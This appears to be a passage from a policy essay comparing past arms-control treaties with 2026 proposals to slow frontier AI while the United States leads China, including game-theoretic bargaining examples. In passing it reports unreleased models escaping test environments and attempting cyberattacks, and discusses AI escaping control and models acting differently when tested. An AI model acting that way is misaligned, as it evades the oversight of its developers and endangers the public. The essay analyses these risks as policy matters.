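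Maurer's account of the ABM Treaty suggests that unequal rivals can also agree because each may expect the terms to favour it. Kissinger told Nixon in 1969 that a deal could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". In 1922 Kato thought Japan would gain by holding a much stronger United States to a fixed ratio, even an unfavourable one.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* lists several ways unequal rivals can come to sign an agreement. One may trick the other, or a politically weak leader may accept poor terms to gain a success at home, as some observers think Gorbachev did. Each side may gain in a different area, as Japan and the United States did in 1922. Or the two may disagree about how the agreement will work out over time.

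Rivals who each seek an advantage can still both gain from an agreement, because each compares it with what it expected without one. Japan expected to fall below 60 per cent of American naval strength, so a guaranteed 60 per cent looked like an improvement. The United States kept its superiority without paying for a building programme that Congress opposed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly preserved the nuclear powers' lead while protecting other countries from each other.

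A government that signs an agreement because it benefits may leave once the benefit is gone. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty because it no longer accepted that a fixed ratio between its fleet and its rivals' fleets served its interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been and could no longer threaten to respond by adding hundreds of missiles a year.

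## Proposals to slow AI while the United States leads China

No treaty limits AI the way the 1922 treaty limited battleships and the 1972 treaty limited missile launchers. In 2026, the leaders of three American AI companies asked for a slowdown, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks. American companies were ahead of their Chinese competitors, by about seven months according to one estimate. A halt would therefore require China to stay behind, just as earlier freezes required the trailing side to do.

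### The events of 2026

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls on AI chips and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing that month with AI on the agenda.

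On 4 June Anthropic published a second paper, *When AI Builds Itself*. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, and called for a way to slow or pause frontier development. Leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, with effective verification. Anthropic thought a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind and achieve much less.

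On 28 July employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary and did not ask for an immediate halt. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later put the number at 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

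In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slowing frontier development. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) connect these calls to incidents in which unreleased models had escaped their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an argument inside the company about how fast it could safely go.

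Xi visited Washington later that month. On 25 September, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting by November. They would also open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

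Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

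Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account. Its report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi wants AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military pledge. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

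None of these agreements limits how capable either country's AI may become. An incident channel and a promise about military use are easier for unequal rivals to accept than a freeze, because neither side has to give up a lead or a chance to catch up.

### Rival strategies

People who want to manage the competition with China disagree about what would make Beijing accept limits, and some doubt that Beijing needs to accept them. The table compares six strategies. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal in *AI 2040*.

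| Strategy | Main premise | What it offers China |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the lead, then negotiate | A large lead buys time for safety and gives Washington influence | Talks on safety |
| Verified mutual halt | Nobody can yet build superintelligence safely | The United States stops too |
| Plan A | A long, open slowdown is safer than a secret race | Access to American research |
| Threat to throttle | China will slow down only if refusing costs it more | Relief from the threat, and a chance to stop being second |
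| Threatened sabotage | Each side can see and disrupt the other's largest projects | A way to stop an American bid for dominance |
| Joint project | No great power will accept another's monopoly | A share of the control and the benefits |

Anthropic's May paper makes the fullest case for extending the lead. Its case relies on the American advantage in compute, citing an analysis that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic also argues that a close race makes companies skip safety tests and makes governments afraid to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go best while the United States has a large advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should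 Approach AI Talks With China* also combines talks with pressure, arguing that Beijing is not very willing to make or keep robust safety commitments.

Proposals to slow AI while the United States leads China rely on a unilateral advantage, but the American leads in atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and multiple warheads each lasted four years or less. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of ignoring contrary evidence. Recent test scores don't clearly support the company's hopes either. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 9 per cent behind their American rivals in May and 3 per cent behind in October.

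A stronger argument for the strategy is that a country that expects to fall further behind may prefer a freeze, as the Soviet Union did with missile defence in 1972. If chip controls convinced Beijing that America's lead would grow, it might want to freeze AI development. But if the American government also expected its lead to grow, it would have less reason to agree.

Amodei called for a slowdown four months after his company published a paper on keeping ahead. The two positions are compatible, because a lead gives the leader time to go slowly. But Chinese officials may find it hard to tell whether the company wants everyone to be careful or wants China to stay behind.

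A verified mutual halt, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, offers China a more definite assurance, because the same limits on training would apply to both countries and American companies could not go on to build superintelligence first. The main objection is that the United States would keep its lead, with better existing models and more chips to run them. China would also have to admit inspectors whose findings could expose its weaknesses.

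Plan A would do more to close the gap, because the leading companies would have to publish their research. This requirement also makes the plan hard for the United States to accept, because publication cannot be undone if the agreement fails. The time left to respond to a breakout would also shrink as compute grew.

Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should offer a mutual deal and be ready to throttle China's progress if it refuses. This gives China more reason to agree, since the terms are better for it and refusing would leave it worse off.

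In the example of two states dividing 100 a year for ten years, the follower would catch up after five years, and both sides would accept a deal that gave it between 32 and 48 a year. Suppose the leader threatens throttling that would keep the follower from catching up until after year eight. Without a deal, the follower's total would fall from 320 to 260 and the leader's would rise from 520 to 580, so both would now accept a deal that gave the follower between 26 and 42 a year. Agreement is no easier, because the follower will settle for less but the leader also demands more. If throttling also cost the leader 4 a year in lost trade, the range would widen to between 26 and 46.

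A threat also has to be conditional, because China gains nothing by agreeing to slow down if the restrictions stay in place anyway. Anthropic wants chip controls to preserve the American lead, whereas Goldstein and Salib would use the threat of throttling to get a deal, and the same restriction can't fully serve both purposes. The November restrictions could become leverage in negotiations. But Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. If it succeeds, the threat will lose much of its force, although Bessent thought China was probably many years behind.

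Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. This needs no treaty or inspectors, and it would help the trailing state most because the leader is the more likely target.

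Deterrence by sabotage depends on each side finding and recognising the other's most dangerous project in time. That becomes harder if better algorithms let smaller or more scattered groups of chips do the work. The rivals would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on how much progress justifies an attack. An attack on a data centre could start a war between two nuclear powers. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, even though China had no bomb to retaliate with.

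The remaining strategy is to build advanced AI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. The plan closely resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 and has the same difficulties. American companies would have to hand over their methods early, China would have to trust an institution in which the United States might have more influence, and both countries would need to know that nobody was running a secret project outside it.

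*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, recommended that the two governments start smaller before the September summit, by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing some research. They could do this without first choosing among the six strategies. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, wants faster work on verification technology and better intelligence on foreign AI development. Both would be useful under almost any of the six.

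### Chinese positions

In public, Beijing has been more willing than Washington to talk about coordination. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi proposed at the September meeting that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, which "must be kept under human control". He said they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

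Xi's call for dialogue and human control would require little sacrifice from China, and he did not propose a cap on capabilities. This makes it less surprising that the follower asked for restraint and the leader refused, which seems the reverse of what one would expect. His objection to countries guarding against each other can also be read as a complaint about American chip controls. The Soviet Union in 1946 and China in 1963 likewise appealed for disarmament on terms that required little sacrifice from them.

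Chinese scholars have been suspicious of American calls for a pause. Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public three days before it published its June proposal. They argued that a reputation for safety was valuable to investors, as was the evidence of rapid progress that Anthropic offered as a warning. Five days after the proposal, Anthropic released two more powerful models. Yao and colleagues also reported that Anthropic's engineers were helping the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations, which they thought made its plea for global restraint less persuasive.

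They are mainly suspicious of Anthropic's commercial motives. They cite analysts who thought a pause would extend the company's advantage over new competitors, and they warn that company-led proposals could become instruments of rivalry between states. They do not directly accuse the United States of using a pause to preserve its national lead. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion column in the American outlet Townhall, reports a remark that comes closer to that accusation. The columnist told someone in Beijing how long it had taken the United States and the Soviet Union to build up nuclear coordination, and the person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but the Cold War precedent may sound less encouraging in Beijing than in Washington.

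There is better evidence that some Chinese researchers share the fear of losing control. In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A year later researchers from Fudan, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* with Western colleagues (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). The paper addresses the same danger, setting out safeguards for when AI does much of the work of developing AI. Anthropic also based its June proposal on this danger.

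Shared concern among scientists doesn't necessarily change what companies do. Anthropic's May paper reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but the number is specific enough to check. Scientists also can't commit their government. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argued at a discussion there that official talks matter because they show that China's leaders have approved the subject, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

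### How AI differs from the early atomic bomb

In the American debate over AI, people who want to race often cite the Manhattan Project, while people who want controls often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and the US energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy.

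One of Gibbons's examples is command and control. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could affect millions of people, but they do it by releasing products. The harm would come later, from many users with their own purposes, and nuclear weapons have no real equivalent. Gibbons still thinks the comparison is a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility. She wants the American government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

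The US government owned every atomic bomb and every plant that could make one in 1946, but private companies develop the leading American models in 2026, so Washington would have to control its own companies before it could promise China anything. It can do so at short notice. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. Developers can also call for limits that their government does not want, as they did in July and September, but Chinese officials have little reason to treat such a call as an American offer.

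AI also spreads faster than knowledge of the bomb did. A Chinese developer can learn from an American model by querying it, and anyone can download the models that companies publish openly. This makes a lead less valuable, which should make the leader more willing to bargain. But it also means that more states and companies might have to join an agreement, and many of them would be much harder to find than a uranium plant. Yao and colleagues add that AI could advance several generations while diplomats were still negotiating a pause.

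The economic costs of controlling AI also differ from those of controlling the bomb. Atomic power was still a hope in 1946, and halting bomb production would not have deprived anyone of a useful product. Companies now sell AI across the economy, and investors expect the next models to be worth more. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion shortly before its June proposal. A halt to training would leave existing products on sale but reduce the companies' expected earnings. AI's commercial growth also gives China a reason to care about chips even if it doesn't expect a war.

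A country that can survive a nuclear attack and destroy its enemy's cities in return gains little from another thousand warheads, so it can tolerate a cap. Nobody has identified a comparable point for AI, beyond which further advances matter less. Anthropic expects a lead in AI to speed up work on chips, biotechnology and materials, and to widen the gap in military technology generally. If so, neither the United States nor China can easily decide that its AI is capable enough.

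That difference is clearer when AI is compared with the 1972 missile agreements than with the 1946 plans. Americans saw no limit to the value of nuclear weapons in the 1940s, and the hydrogen bomb seemed to show that there was none. A plateau in the military value of AI may also become visible only later.

### A danger that may strike the winner

Advanced AI could escape the control of whoever builds it first, so the leading country might win the race and still suffer a catastrophe. The atomic bomb was different because it endangered the country it was dropped on far more than the country that built it.

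In another invented example, two countries have 100 to divide. If they race and nothing goes wrong, the leader gets 90 and the follower 10. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If both hold back, they avoid that danger and can divide the 100 as they like. When racing carries no risk of catastrophe, the leader needs at least 90 to accept a deal and the follower needs at least 10, so neither can gain from one. If both think a race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader needs only 45 and the follower 5, which leaves 50 to share.

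The two governments may judge the danger differently:

| Leader's estimate of the danger | Follower's estimate | Leader needs | Follower needs | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 81 | 9 | 10 |
| 10% | 50% | 81 | 5 | 14 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 | 9 | 46 |
| 50% | 50% | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The leader's estimate of the danger matters much more than the follower's, because the leader expects more from the race and so has more to lose if it goes wrong. If only the follower is worried, a deal is possible in principle, but the follower can get at most 19. The leader would accept an equal division only if it estimated the danger at more than about 44 per cent.

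The public positions of Trump and Xi resemble the second row, with a confident leader and a more cautious follower. On these numbers, China could get a deal only by accepting a very inferior position, which Goldstein and Salib think it would refuse. The example leaves out China's chance of catching up, which would lead China to demand better terms.

Fear of catastrophe also gives each government a reason to hide how worried it is, because admitting fear would weaken its bargaining position whether it is ahead or behind. Public statements are therefore poor evidence of what either government believes. If Chinese officials think the danger is small, they may also see an American warning and proposal to stop as a trick to slow China down, and American officials may see Chinese proposals the same way.

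Two countries that both fear AI may still have reason to break an agreement to slow it. Suppose they divide the 100 equally, but either could take all of it by developing AI in secret while the other waits. A country would expect to gain by cheating if it thought its own project had less than a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the leader received 70 and the follower 30, the leader would expect to gain only if it put the risk below 30 per cent, while the follower would expect to gain at any risk below 70 per cent. Worse terms for the follower therefore make it more likely to cheat. A government may also trust its own scientists more than its rival's, and conclude that the race is dangerous but that its own secret project is not.

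A Chinese government that expected American AI to escape control could not tolerate a few years of inferiority the way Stalin did after 1945, because the escaped AI would endanger China too. It would have more reason to accept poor terms, but also more reason to sabotage the American project. The United States might gain something by stopping alone if its own AI was the most immediate danger. Halting hydrogen bomb development in 1950 would have offered it no comparable protection.

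According to China Daily, James Lewis, a former American negotiator with China, thought arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI because perceptions of the risk differed and negotiators lacked the necessary data. He suggested beginning with standards and guidelines. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on how to test whether a model might escape control and whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. These exchanges would not require either country to slow down, and they might bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. However, the most convincing evidence would probably come from each side's most advanced models, which neither will want to show.
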